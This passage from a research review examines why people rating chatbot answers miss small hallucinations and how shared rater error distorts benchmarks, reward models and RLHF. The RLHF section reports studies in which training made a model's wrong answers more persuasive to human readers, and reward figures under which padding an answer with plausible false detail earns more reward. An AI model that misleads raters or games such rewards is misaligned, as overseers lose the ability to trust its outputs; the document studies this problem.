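A more basic problem with applying partial matching to chatbot answers is that the theory is about people who know the truth and fail to use it. Beucler and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people could answer. Nahar and colleagues used questions about popular misconceptions, so many of their participants probably had no correct fact to compare with the answer. Ratings of major hallucinations also suggest this. People who know the story of Noah aren't fooled when Nixon's name replaces his, yet in 2024 participants who were given no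 warning put 27% of major hallucinations on the accurate side of the scale.

The position of the error matters too. Raposo and Marques (2013) explain that readers tend to assume background details in a sentence are true and process them only shallowly. Readers could therefore miss a false date mentioned in passing. That tendency can't explain why someone would accept a pale violet Sun, because the question was about the Sun's colour.

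### Missing knowledge

A reader who doesn't know the correct answer may still notice that a detail in a response looks odd. With nothing to check it against, they judge the response by everything else in it. If the rest seems sensible, they might give it a 4 for accuracy but remain unsure, because they still don't know whether the odd detail is right. The same reader can judge a major hallucination more easily, since they don't need to know astronomy to doubt a story about a secret kept by the world's space agencies.

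This explanation predicts both the accurate ratings and the low confidence in them, and people do sometimes react this way. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026), 16 academic researchers thought aloud while using chatbots for their own work. One came across an unfamiliar term and said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful", then decided not to check it. Another admitted to accepting unfamiliar information if it sounded plausible. Others took unfamiliarity as a reason to be more careful.

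Confidence ratings collected by Beucler and colleagues also suggest that ignorance causes more doubt than overlooking a mismatch. People who got a sound question wrong, presumably because they didn't know the answer, had an average confidence of only 39.7. That figure includes people who chose "don't know", so it probably exaggerates how doubtful people are when they guess.

Lack of knowledge can lower confidence specifically in minor hallucinations only if the fabrications stand out. A reader who knows nothing about Napoleon should be as unsure about his true height, 5 feet 6.5, as about a false height of 5 feet 4, because they can't check either number and neither looks strange. If lack of knowledge explains the dip in confidence, the dip should come mainly from fabrications that look odd, such as the pale violet Sun, and should nearly disappear for wrong numbers that look ordinary.

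People who doubt an answer because they can't check it should become more confident when they have search results containing the truth. In 2025, though, confidence was still lowest for minor hallucinations in both groups that had them. The confidence gap between major and minor hallucinations was slightly smaller in those groups, but this could easily be due to chance, and some participants may not have read the search results.

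People can accept an error even when they know the correct fact. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether participants knew the fact behind each distorted question. When they excluded the questions people couldn't answer, the share of errors that people missed fell only from 54% to 52%. Partial matching may therefore explain why some readers accept an error in an answer, while missing knowledge explains why others accept the same error. Missing knowledge probably matters more for the TruthfulQA questions, because it can also explain why so many people accepted the major hallucinations.

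### Limited effort

The heuristic-systematic model, developed by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken in the 1980s, describes two ways of judging a message. People can use simple rules, such as "detailed answers are usually right", or they can analyze the content carefully. Careful analysis takes effort, so people stop once they are as confident as they want to be.

A rater who skims an answer and feels sure enough to stop checking will miss a small fabrication. It is less clear why a rater who still feels unsure would stop. Raters may need much less than certainty before they stop checking. The ratings in the 2025 experiment had no consequences, so participants may have been content with moderate confidence.

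Such a threshold could produce the dip in confidence. Many genuine answers and some absurd ones would put a reader well above the threshold at first glance. A minor hallucination might need more thought, and the reader would stop as soon as they reached the threshold. People should then spend longest on minor hallucinations, and paying them for correct ratings should raise their confidence most when they rate these answers.

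Alternatively, raters may stop thinking because they lack the relevant knowledge and expect further thought to be useless. A person who has never learned the colour of the Sun can't work it out by rereading the answer. A reliable source could greatly increase this person's confidence, but payment would have little effect.

More effort helps, but only somewhat. In the experiment by Beucler and colleagues, people correctly rejected 20% of the distorted questions under time pressure and 36% with no time limit. They were more likely to change their first answer if they had been unsure of it, so doubt prompted some useful thinking. But on 63% of the distorted questions, people were wrong both times.

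Money also had a small effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered some students 30 cents for each correct answer and took away 30 cents for each mistake, so a perfect score was worth €12. These students fell for an average of 8.1 of 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.6 among students who received no bonus. Kamas and colleagues simplified the task for some participants by telling them only to look for errors, without answering the questions. These participants missed 38% of the errors, almost the same as the 37% missed by people who did both. People who enjoy thinking were no better at rating minor hallucinations, which is another reason to doubt that laziness explains most of the mistakes.

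Effort matters more when people decide whether to look something up. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed researchers weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. One checked a chatbot's quotation against the paper it came from, found it there, and accepted the next two without checking. Several others put off checking until they needed the information for something they were writing. Someone who is putting off checking might reasonably report doubt about an answer without yet looking it up.

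### Conflicting considerations

The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed, in his self-consistency model, that a person facing a choice calls a few considerations to mind, picks the option most of them favour, and feels confident to the extent that they agree. An answer with a minor hallucination raises considerations on both sides, because most of its details seem right and one seems wrong. This is probably the best explanation for why people would find these answers "perplexing", as Nahar and colleagues suggest they did.

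The model also predicts who should be confident. Suppose that a reader thinks of five considerations about a false answer, each with a 70% chance of suggesting that the answer is accurate. The probability that at least three of the five do so is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84,

so about 84% of readers would accept the answer. On average, those readers would have 77% of their considerations on their side. The 16% who rejected it would have only 64% on theirs, and should be less confident even though they are right. Confidence would then show how popular a judgment is, whether or not it is correct.

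Beucler and colleagues found the opposite. Only about a fifth of first answers to distorted questions were right, but confidence averaged 93.7 for the right answers and 72.1 for the wrong ones. This is probably because someone who remembers that the ark was Noah's can be sure of the answer, whatever else comes to mind. The self-consistency model should work better for people who don't know the fact and have to judge from general impressions. In that group, it would be hard to tell from people's doubt which of them had been fooled.

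Major hallucinations are also hard to explain with this account. If their middling accuracy ratings came from readers with mixed thoughts, confidence should have been at least as low as for minor hallucinations. The model can still fit the results if each reader's thoughts were all favorable or all unfavorable, but readers disagreed with one another. Researchers could test this by asking people to list their reasons for and against each answer.

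Research on perception raises a different objection. *Metacognition during illusory evidence manipulation* describes a "positive evidence bias", in which people's confidence rises with the evidence for their choice even when there is stronger evidence against it. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* reviews experiments in which one condition makes people more confident without making them more accurate. If raters had this bias, the many true details in a minor hallucination would keep their confidence high despite the strange detail. But this research concerns simple visual judgments, such as which of two patches has more dots, and people may treat a strange claim in a text differently.

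### Surface cues

Readers also judge answers by features that have little to do with accuracy. The clearest recent evidence comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 5,151 people in the United States. Each participant saw one exchange with a chatbot about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. The chatbot's reply was right or wrong, and most versions came with a factuality indicator, such as a confidence label or source icons.

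Participants gave wrong replies an average accuracy rating of 3.63 and right ones 3.78, on the same 1-to-5 scale that Nahar and colleagues used. By a rough calculation from these results, a randomly chosen right reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 55% of the time. The errors could be serious, such as a starting dose five times too high in the wrong medical reply. Participants had to look at the exchange for at least 30 seconds, so hurried reading can't fully explain why the ratings were so similar.

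Confidence labels affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was correct. Replies labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence 3.62, whether or not the reply was correct. In separate interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that people understood such labels in different ways. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked. Some took a percentage as the chance that the reply was right and others as the share of it that was accurate, and accuracy scales have much the same ambiguity.

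Wording can persuade people even when they see no answer to evaluate. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants very hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. In every language tested, they relied too heavily on openings that expressed certainty. They were also more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

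Raters may rely more on surface cues when the work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated chatbot answers in three rounds. They often blurred the distinctions between criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But both the tasks and the rating forms changed from round to round, so the harder tasks may not have caused the greater reliance on surface cues.

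Making a text less fluent can counter this effect. According to *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people caught more Moses-type errors when the question was in a font that was hard to read, but they also gave fewer correct answers to a question that contained no error. The font seems to have made them trust their first thought less, whether it was right or wrong.

Surface cues help explain why people give false answers high ratings, but they don't explain the dip in confidence as easily. All three kinds of answer in the 2025 experiment came from the same models and were about the same length, so good style should have made people more confident about all of them. However, some major hallucinations had a sensational tone, which could have helped people reject them confidently. Part of the confidence gap between minor and major hallucinations might therefore come from some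 major ones being unusually easy to judge, without any special doubt about the minor ones. This still wouldn't explain why people were less confident about minor hallucinations than about genuine answers.

### What users say they notice

Users' own accounts help check these theories, although people can describe only the errors they noticed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds of those who used chatbots said they had come across hallucinations. When asked how they had recognized them, 58% of this group mentioned poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

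These are the signs of a major hallucination. A minor one would show few of them, so, unsurprisingly, few people reported relying on a vague feeling. Another 14% didn't know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." This doubt is about chatbots in general and wouldn't help a person decide which answer to question.

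In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that 45% were quite or extremely confident in their ability to judge the accuracy of what chatbots tell them, and only 5% were not at all confident. On average, users were divided over whether they check answers only when something seems obviously false. Those who do would check few minor hallucinations.

Some people notice a small error and decide that it doesn't matter. Six of the 16 researchers in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues pointed out inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. One noticed that a chatbot had written "GPT-4" in its summary of a paper that used GPT-4v, but said that this "amounts to the same thing". Reder and Kusbit had ruled out this kind of tolerance as an explanation of the Moses illusion, but they had told their participants to report errors. The researchers in the Visani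 Scozzi study were free to ignore errors that made no difference to their work.

Tolerance of small errors would raise accuracy ratings without necessarily lowering confidence. People can also react differently to the same feature, such as references. One researcher was pleased to see a list of references in an academic format, while another grew suspicious because chatbots had invented references before.

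### How to tell the explanations apart

The theories make different predictions about people who accept a small error. The table lists what each predicts would happen if participants also marked the words they found suspicious.

| Explanation | Who accepts the error | Their confidence | Words they mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial matching, simple version | Many people who know the fact | As high as for the genuine answer | None |
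| Partial matching in two steps | Many people who know the fact | Lower, especially if the false detail is a poor match | Sometimes the false detail |
| Missing knowledge | Mostly people who don't know the fact | Lower if the false detail looks odd | The false detail, if it looks odd |
| Limited effort | People who stop thinking early | Higher if correct ratings earn money, unless they expect more thought to be useless | More after a longer look |
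| Conflicting considerations | People with more reasons for the answer than against it | Higher than among people who reject it, if most accept it | Details that count against the answer |
| Surface cues | People in general, more often if the wording is certain | Higher if the wording is certain | Few |

To compare these predictions, researchers would first need to find out what each participant knows. They could ask open questions a few days earlier, such as what colour the Sun is when viewed from space, and mix them with many others to hide the purpose. Testing knowledge afterwards would be less reliable because reading a distorted question can make people worse at recalling the true fact, as Beucler and colleagues point out.

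Participants would then read answers that differ in a single detail, so that a grossly false answer sounds no more sensational than a slightly false one. For each answer, they would say whether it contains a false statement, rate their confidence in that judgment, and then mark any suspicious words. The marking comes last because searching for suspicious words could create the doubt that the researchers want to measure.

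Most of the answers shown to people in an experiment should be true. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that people catch errors better when errors are common, so an experiment in which two thirds of the answers are false may make people look more vigilant than they are in everyday use.

Researchers would learn the most by comparing people who accept the same small error but differ in whether they know the fact. If only those who don't know it are less confident than they would be about the correct answer, missing knowledge is the better explanation. If those who know it are less confident too, they probably sensed a mismatch but failed to identify it. Researchers could test the role of effort by paying half the participants for correct judgments and timing how long everyone reads. They would need a large sample, since Speckmann and Unkelbach needed about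 300 people to detect the effect of their payments.

The marks would also need a baseline, because some people will be suspicious of "white" in the genuine answer about the Sun. The test is whether more people mark "pale violet" in the false one. If people who accept the false answer mark the colour no more often than readers of the genuine answer do, their doubt may be real, but it won't show where the error is.

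## What these ratings do to benchmarks and training

Developers often collect more ratings to make up for unreliable ones. This works when raters make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. But most raters accept the same minor hallucinations, so extra ratings only make the wrong label look better supported.

### Shared and random error

Random error can make two people rate the same answer differently, for example because one is tired, clicks the wrong button or happens to know the subject. Shared error pushes most raters in the same direction, as the popular belief that Napoleon was short might do. Averaging *n* independent ratings shrinks the typical random error in proportion to 1/√*n*, so with 100 raters it is a tenth of what it would be with one, but averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

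A majority vote can even do worse than one rater. In the 2024 experiment, participants who saw no warning flagged 25% of minor hallucinations as inaccurate. Suppose five raters each flag such an answer independently with that probability. The chance that at least three of them do so is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.10.

If each rater independently caught 25% of minor hallucinations, a majority vote of five raters would catch about 10% of them, and a majority vote of 15 would catch fewer than 2%. Adding raters makes the vote more likely to match the most common judgment, so it helps only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

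The 25% is an average, and some fabrications are easier to see than others. If 60% of raters would flag one fabrication and 5% would flag another, a majority vote among five raters would catch the first 68% of the time and the second almost never. Voting therefore makes labels more accurate for visible errors and less accurate for subtle ones.

An answer that only a few raters flag is still more suspect than one that nobody flags, because participants flagged only 9% of genuine answers. Under the same assumptions, at least two of five raters would flag 37% of minor hallucinations but only 7% of genuine answers. A developer who checked every answer with at least two flags would therefore find far more minor hallucinations than one who waited for a majority.

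In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online raters used web searches to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the most common of about five ratings per sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%. If every sentence had been equally hard and the raters' mistakes independent, five raters would have reached about 90%. Much of the shortfall probably comes from sentences that misled several raters.

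According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), developers of reward models commonly treat each annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under that assumption, more labels give a better estimate of what people prefer. But if most people prefer an answer that contains a fabrication, even a perfect estimate will rank that answer higher.

### How votes become rewards

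Developers fit a reward model's scores, called rewards, to people's choices between pairs of answers. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

Elo ratings follow the same curve on a different scale, so multiplying a gap in Elo points by ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058, converts it to a gap in reward. The table uses this conversion on the deliberately flawed answers that Wu and Aji tested in 2023 to show how much reward a correct answer of about 100 words would lose with each change.

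| Change to the answer | Reward lost, crowd | Reward lost, experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Several minor factual errors | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Several major factual errors | 0.38 | 1.55 |
| Occasional spelling mistakes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Frequent grammatical mistakes | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| About half the length | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Under the crowd's votes, removing one minor error is worth about 0.10, while lengthening a correct answer from 50 words to 100 is worth about 0.70. A long answer with one minor error has an expected score of about 65% against a short correct one. With about three minor errors, it would still be favored, at 59%. The crowd also penalized spelling mistakes more than a single invented fact.

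The crowd rated short answers with one minor error 32 Elo points above correct short answers. This may be chance, or an invented name or number may have looked like useful detail. Either way, a reward model trained on these votes would reward the error.

A language model that can write a long, correct answer would earn the rewards for both accuracy and length. The two rewards conflict when the model has nothing more to add that is both relevant and true, because another 50 words of plausible detail would then raise its total reward more than one small error would lower it.

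The votes also provide little information about small errors. The crowd only slightly prefers a correct answer to one with a minor error, and by a rough calculation, a developer would need about 1,700 comparisons to distinguish that preference from an even split. Detecting the preference for longer answers would take about 35.

These figures come from answers GPT-4 wrote in 2023, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure current systems. Developers can also correct for length or pay annotators to check facts. The experts' column shows that better raters help a great deal with major errors, but even the experts valued length about five times as much as the absence of one minor error.

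### What annotators and users miss

Crowd workers miss many factual errors in ordinary model output. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from five language models, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to write cautiously or authoritatively. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves.

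| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to the crowd | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. A benchmark that used the crowd's labels would have ranked the three tones in the wrong order. An assertive tone seems to have misled most raters in the same way.

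The researchers' percentages are based on only about 6, 12 and 14 faulty answers, so the true order of the tones is uncertain. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is much more certain, at least for the authoritative answers. Part of this gap may come from voting, because Hosking and colleagues used the most common of several annotations for each answer.

Overall quality scores reflected factual errors even less directly. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group score answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Factual errors lowered these scores, but by much less than a refusal to answer did. In the experiment on tone, more assertive answers also received higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on these scores may therefore produce more assertive answers, which make errors harder for raters to find.

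In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes errors more convincing. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a language model with a reward model.) They trained a small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. In one version, the reward model was trained on visitors' votes on Arena. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them.

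The readers accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the model's training and 70.2% afterwards, although the model had barely improved at the task. They also became more likely to accept wrong answers with high confidence. If training generally had this effect, people would feel less doubt about small errors, and their recorded confidence would become less useful over time.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems with the training. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being correct. With the full stories and a newer language model, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

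Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human readers, so their criticism does not challenge the finding that people who had the story in front of them accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. But it does remove most of the reason to think that ordinary training produces such answers. The researchers still consider the risk plausible, especially when developers train on feedback from users instead of paid annotators.

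Users' written complaints are a better signal than their likes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), the researchers planted small errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by swapping a name or reversing cause and effect. They asked language models to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback. A large model repaired 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. A small model repaired 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

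Real complaints also raised the share of problems in real conversations that the large model resolved, from 70% to 89%. But only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan is stating a personal preference, and a developer who treated this as a factual correction would be adding noise to the training data.

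People also have to notice an error before they can complain about it. In 2024, participants gave minor hallucinations nearly two likes for every dislike, so developers who rely on complaints will hear about only some of these errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that complaints are useful once people make them, but how many errors lead to a complaint is a separate question.

### Weighting ratings by confidence

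Developers could record raters' confidence and give less weight to low-confidence ratings. In training, they would minimize *L* = Σ *w*ᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the reward model's error on comparison *i* and *w*ᵢ is that comparison's weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weights based on how consistent annotators are, and developers could use reported confidence instead.

The 2025 experiment suggests that weighting ratings in proportion to confidence would only slightly reduce the influence of mistaken ones. Average confidence was 3.53 for minor hallucinations and 3.91 for genuine answers, so a rating of a minor hallucination would count, on average, about 90% as much as a rating of a genuine answer.

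Weighting votes by confidence can raise or lower the share of votes accepting a single answer, depending on which raters are less confident. Suppose again that 70% of raters accept a minor hallucination. If they are less confident than the other raters (3.35 against 3.95), weighting lowers their share of the vote to 66%. If they are more confident (3.65 against 3.25), their share rises to 72%. The published averages are consistent with both cases. Steeper weights would make the change larger in either direction.

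Most existing methods infer confidence instead of having annotators report it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights each comparison by how much annotators agree. The basic weight is 1 minus the entropy of the votes, so it is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they split evenly. With five equally reliable annotators, a vote of 3 to 2 would get a weight of about 0.03 and a vote of 4 to 1 about 0.28. This sensibly plays down random disagreement, but it gives full weight to a mistake that all five annotators make.

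*RE-PO* (2025) instead gives less weight during training to labels that look implausible. In one example, the task was to reply with a single category number, but the preferred answer added a long series of irrelevant and partly false explanations. The method gave that label a weight of about 0.04. However, that answer is more like a major hallucination than a minor one. A label that favours a well-written answer with one wrong date would probably look much more plausible.

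Some evidence suggests that selecting confident labels can improve training. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled preferences for training a larger one. For one pair of models, training on the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident gave an average score of 70.0 on the paper's accuracy measure, compared with 66.7 for all of its labels and 65.7 for human labels. But this confidence was a model's, computed the same way for every item, and the data concerned helpfulness and harmlessness in general, so people's confidence about facts could behave quite differently.

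*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) comes closer, because its annotators rated their own confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each of 100 sets of stories, two people read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. GPT-5 judged the same sets and also rated its confidence.

GPT-5 gave its highest confidence rating to 69 of the sets. On these, annotators agreed with it 94.6% of the time when their own confidence was 4 and 97.0% when it was 5, but less often when they were unsure. People's confidence was therefore informative in this task. When GPT-5's confidence was 4, the more confident annotators agreed with it less often, at a rate no better than chance.

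The result makes it worth testing whether confidence can be used to identify people's mistakes about minor hallucinations, but it doesn't show that this would work. The task was not factual, and no one planted subtle errors in the stories to fool the readers. Agreeing with a model also doesn't make a person right, since the two can agree confidently because both missed the same thing.

### An "unsure" option

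A simpler method is to let raters say that they don't know, so that doubtful raters don't have to choose a side. This takes no extra time. The 2024 experiment gives some idea of how well it would work. Unwarned participants chose "Unsure" for about 25% of minor hallucinations and 19% of genuine answers.

Removing these ratings would not fix the labels, because about two thirds of the remaining ratings of minor hallucinations would still be on the accurate side. The option removes some guesses, but most people who accept a minor hallucination are willing to commit to a rating.

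How "unsure" votes are counted also matters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* leaves tie votes out when measuring agreement, on the grounds that they express uncertainty or indifference rather than an opposing view. That is reasonable, but it can produce a confident label despite widespread doubt. If three annotators declare a tie and two prefer answer A, only the two votes for A count, and the comparison looks unanimous.

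Payment can also discourage people from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues paid people who judged computer programs $2 for answering "unsure". A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, so a rater who thought a program was as likely to be right as wrong could expect $5 from claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

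A proper scoring rule removes this incentive by paying raters the most, on average, when they report their true confidence. For instance, a researcher could pay raters in proportion to 1 − (*x* − *p*)², where *p* is the stated probability that an answer is correct and *x* is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A rater who thinks an answer is equally likely to be correct or incorrect expects to earn 0.75 by saying 50% and 0.5 by claiming certainty. The researcher has to know whether at least some of the answers are correct, which is a problem when the ratings are meant to determine that.

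Jain and colleagues gave their raters the option "Can't confidently assess", asked them to avoid it and scored it as incorrect. This approach is fair for comparing people with a system that must always decide, but recording these responses separately would be more useful for finding subtle errors.

### Sending doubtful answers to experts

Raters' doubt could also be used to choose which answers get a more expensive check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain minor hallucinations and the other 900 are genuine. At the 2024 rates, with one rater per answer, raters would mark about 195 answers "Unsure". Experts who checked all 195 without error would find about 25 of the 100 minor hallucinations.

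That is hardly better than choosing at random, since 195 random answers would include about 20 with minor hallucinations. Of the about 106 answers that raters had called inaccurate, roughly 25 would contain minor hallucinations, which is a higher proportion. On these figures, a low accuracy rating is a better reason to call an expert than an "Unsure". The two groups together would contain half of the minor hallucinations, and raters would have accepted the rest as accurate.

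A five-point confidence scale might work better than a single "Unsure" option because it also records slight doubts from people who rated accuracy a 4. Researchers could test this with the individual ratings from 2025 by calculating what share of the least confident 20% were for minor hallucinations. If that share was no higher than among all the ratings, confidence would not help them choose what to check.

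Jain and colleagues showed that this kind of routing can work when low confidence predicts errors. They built an AI rater that searches the web and judges whether a sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. It was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or less. The majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3% of those 280. Giving them to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

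The AI rater's confidence determined which sentences went to ordinary online raters. This worked because the AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well and people had less trouble than the AI with the same sentences. It isn't clear that either condition would hold if answers went to experts when raters were unsure. In Wu and Aji's experiment, well-educated readers gave correct answers an expected score of only 54% against answers with one minor error, so experts would need time and sources to check answers, as well as a degree.

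Experts should also check a random sample of the answers that raters confidently accepted. This would show how often raters all miss an error without doubting their ratings. If experts found errors in 8% of the sample, a developer could estimate that about 8% of the other confidently accepted answers also contain errors.

### Rating claim by claim

Having raters judge each statement in an answer separately would remove the ambiguity of a 4 on the accuracy scale. A rater reading the answer about swallowed gum, for instance, would have to judge the claim about two weeks on its own, and the true statements around it could no longer make up for it.

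Jain and colleagues used single sentences because they found it easier to establish the correct label for a sentence than for a whole answer. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round, when the pool had more practice. Jain and colleagues did not compare these results with ratings of whole answers, the usual method, so it is unclear how much rating single sentences improves accuracy.

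Asking about accuracy separately is a weaker remedy. When Wu and Aji did this, it made little difference to the crowd workers, who still had to find the error in 100 words. Hosking and colleagues also showed crowd workers some answers next to the wrong request. The workers marked these answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgment of its facts.

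Rating claims separately can produce many false alarms. Suppose an answer contains ten true claims and a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If one flag is enough to reject the answer, the rater would reject about 40% of such answers. Longer answers would be rejected more often, which might usefully offset the usual preference for length but would still be unfair. The method is also expensive, and it misses errors of omission.

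The results also depend on how a developer combines the ratings. If the score is the share of true claims, an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 90%, about what a lenient rater would have given the whole answer. If any false claim makes the answer fail, it scores zero. Neither rule is right for every purpose, because a false claim about a drug's dose matters more than one about the year the drug first went on sale.

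The Arabic benchmark HalluScore shows how a scoring rule can hide small errors that annotators have found. Alansari and Luqman leave partial hallucinations out of the main hallucination rates and report them in a separate column. The column is marked as percentages, but its values, which range from 0.00 to 0.04, must be fractions, because one answer out of 827 would be 0.12%. The partial hallucination rate was therefore about 3% for Claude Opus and 1% for GPT-5.

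Counting the partial hallucinations would raise Claude Opus's factual hallucination rate from 33% to about 36%, and GPT-5's from 25% to about 26%. The difference is small partly because the researchers asked for short answers without extra detail. Claude Opus wrote about 25 words per answer and GPT-5 about eight. For answers of several hundred words, leaving false details out of the count could change the results much more.

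### Help from model judges

Language models now do much of the judging, and they can do it better than untrained people. The AI rater built by Jain and colleagues beat individual human raters by more than 12 percentage points. Even in 2023, GPT-4 distinguished correct answers from those with several major errors much more clearly than Wu and Aji's crowd raters did, with an expected score of 97% for the correct answer.

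But GPT-4 did less well with small errors. The correct answer's expected score against one with a single minor error was 60%. GPT-4 also tended to rate a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one, and sometimes did so even when the errors were major and it had detected them. Newer models are surely better at finding mistakes, but a judge can find an error and still give it too little weight.

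A model can also help a human rater instead of replacing one. Jain and colleagues tested several forms of help on the 280 sentences that their AI rater found hard. People in this round were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when shown search results and selected quotations. When they were also shown the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, they did not do significantly better than people working alone.

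The reason was overreliance. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. Quotations suit minor hallucinations well because readers can see the error when a quotation gives the correct height or date, whereas they have to take a verdict on trust.

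Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate than when they worked alone. A developer who introduces an assistant would have to keep checking whether it still helps.

Model judges also make shared errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases in which a large model had repaired a planted error only with a user's feedback. They showed a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the repaired answer and the version without feedback, which still contained the error. The judge preferred the repaired answer in only 54.6% of these cases, and otherwise preferred the faulty version or declared a tie. For real conversations, the figure was 34%.

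These cases were unusually hard, since the large model had failed to find the problem by itself. The result for real conversations is also less reliable, because the automatic check for repaired answers agreed only weakly with human annotators there (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). Still, models seem to have trouble judging errors they can't repair on their own. When the large model judged a smaller model's answers, it chose the repaired version 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72.2% of the time for those it could fix only with feedback.

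Several copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a second opinion. Judges help most when they misjudge different answers than the people they assist do. A developer can check this by comparing both groups' ratings with a set of carefully verified answers.

### The risk of dropping doubtful ratings

Deleting low-confidence ratings is the easiest way to use recorded confidence, but also the most dangerous. People were least confident about minor hallucinations, so deleting these ratings would tend to remove the answers with subtle errors. The remaining ratings would look more reliable because the hard cases were gone.

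The 2024 figures show how misleading this could be. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's answers are genuine and 10% contain minor hallucinations. A typical unwarned rater would judge about 67% of the answers correctly. If the developer deletes the "Unsure" ratings, the apparent accuracy rises to 84%, even though nobody has found any more errors.

Deleting individual ratings would change the mix of answers only slightly, but a stricter rule would change it more. Suppose five people rate each answer and the developer keeps only the answers that no rater was unsure about. If the raters act independently, the share of answers with minor hallucinations falls from 10% to about 7%. The language model would appear to hallucinate over a quarter less often, even though it wrote the same answers.

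Thennal D K and Hatzel warn of the same problem in their study of stories. Keeping only the judgments in which GPT-5 was most confident raised its agreement with people from 81.0% to 92.8%, but they note that this probably favours the easier sets. Agreement was only about 55% on the 31 sets that the filter would remove. The filter did little harm in their study, because the main findings were similar without it. But in a test of whether people or models can detect subtle errors, it would remove the most important items.

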